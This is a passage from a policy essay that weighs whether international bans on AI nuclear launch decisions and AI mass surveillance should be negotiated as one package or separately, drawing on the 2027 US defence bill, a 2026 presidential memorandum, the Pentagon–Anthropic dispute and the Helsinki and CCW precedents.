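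The committee approved the whole defence bill by 18 votes to 9, with both Slotkin and Gillibrand voting against it (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Summary*, 2026). They may have objected to other parts of the bill, which authorises more than a trillion dollars of spending. A vote to open debate in the full Senate failed in July (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its own version but the Senate had not (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The House committee's text had left more to the Pentagon, so the two chambers could still drop the launch ban when they negotiate a final text.

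If the ban becomes law, an American president could sign the matching international promise without changing anything at home. But the promise would give the United States even less leverage with China, for the reason The Diplomat gives. That loss is worth accepting because a statute restrains the United States whether or not China signs.

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security is a weaker substitute. He told the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it reliable, steerable, controllable and accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026). He also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and 120 days to speed up its purchases of AI models, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA*. The updated directive must ensure that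 AI systems respect the chain of command.

This requirement should stop software from acting without authority, but a president has the authority to switch on an automatic launch system. It limits surveillance even less, because a system that monitors protesters on a general's orders operates within the chain of command. A later president can also replace the memorandum without asking Congress.

### When a company sets the limits

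After Hegseth ordered suppliers on 9 January 2026 to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* reports that the Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, ended its contract and told federal agencies to cut ties with it, and that Anthropic sued over the designation. Liang describes the Pentagon's actions as unprecedented.

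The Pentagon says the limits were unnecessary. Its spokesman said it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*. Hegseth wants models "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", NOTUS reports. There is a good democratic argument for his position, since voters can remove a president but not a company's board. A commander also needs to know that software will not block a lawful order in the middle of an operation.

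Anthropic feared that the government could exploit loopholes in the existing rules. For example, if the law allows the government to buy location data without a warrant, a promise to obey the law does not rule out mass surveillance. A company is also free to decline a sale.

The Pentagon was entitled to buy from another supplier. It is harder to justify telling other agencies to drop the company, though officials might reply that a supplier's limits could still apply through a contractor's software. Getto (2026), in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, argues that the law should set the boundaries, not the Pentagon or Silicon Valley acting alone. This seems right, and it would address the best argument on each side. Getto would then expand the US-China statement into a wider accord. He also writes that the Trump administration has rolled the statement back, but that is hard to reconcile with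 the administration's promise to the NPT conference in May 2026 to keep a human in the loop.

Limits that companies set on the use of their AI are a useful stopgap against mass surveillance, especially where legislators are slow. They cannot replace a treaty, because a government can choose a more compliant supplier. They do almost nothing to keep nuclear launch under human control, which was not part of this dispute, and a state could automate launch without a supplier.

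### One package or two?

The best precedent for negotiating the two rules together is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. The Soviet Union wanted other countries to accept Europe's post-war borders, and Western governments wanted promises on human rights, so 35 states put both in one political declaration. Soviet dissidents soon formed a group to monitor the human rights promises. Moscow would hardly have made those promises if it had not wanted the borders accepted.

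Negotiating the two agreements together could also draw wider support, because privacy campaigners and nuclear disarmament groups would lobby for the same text, and governments without nuclear weapons would have the surveillance ban to implement. If the talks are separate, leaders may sign the easier nuclear rule first, announce that they have dealt with dangerous AI, and lose interest in banning mass surveillance.

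But a package works only if each side badly wants something in it. The table gives invented values for what three kinds of government would gain or lose from each rule.

| Government | Nuclear rule | Surveillance rule | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed state with large intelligence agencies | +2 | −6 | −4 |
| Non-nuclear democracy | +3 | +1 | +4 |
| Non-nuclear state that monitors dissidents | +3 | −5 | −2 |

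If governments sign whatever benefits them, all three accept the nuclear rule on its own, but only the democracy also accepts the surveillance rule. If the two are combined, only the democracy signs, so the surveillance rule gains no members and the nuclear rule loses the one state with nuclear weapons. That state would sign the package only if the nuclear rule were worth more than 6 to it. It probably isn't, because a government that already plans to keep humans in charge can easily accept the rule but gains only a little reassurance about its rivals, which is a weak incentive to accept anything else in return.

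The American defence bill shows how easily negotiators can keep the nuclear rule and weaken the surveillance rule when the two are proposed together. Slotkin and Gillibrand proposed both, and the Republican-led committee accepted a categorical ban on AI launch decisions alongside weaker language on surveillance. Democrats wrote that weaker language themselves, perhaps because they expected Republicans to reject anything stronger, so the case does not prove that Republicans would have refused a stronger rule.

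Separate talks would also suit the UN's structure. The General Assembly's Third Committee handles human rights and its First Committee handles disarmament, and governments usually send different diplomats to each. A joint negotiation would need interior ministers, intelligence chiefs and nuclear commanders to agree on one text.

As a compromise, drafters could follow the model of the CCW, a short general treaty with separate protocols. A state must accept at least two of the protocols to join, and the others are optional. An AI treaty could let states join by accepting either the nuclear protocol or the surveillance one, so a state's refusal of one would not delay the other. But drafting the general treaty would take time, and holdouts could stall both protocols by arguing over its voting rules.

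Diplomats should negotiate the two rules separately, because the United States and China could agree the nuclear rule without any other government's consent, and states willing to limit surveillance don't need a nuclear power's permission to begin. Campaigners can still ask for both rules together, since doing so does no harm and may bring each cause new supporters.
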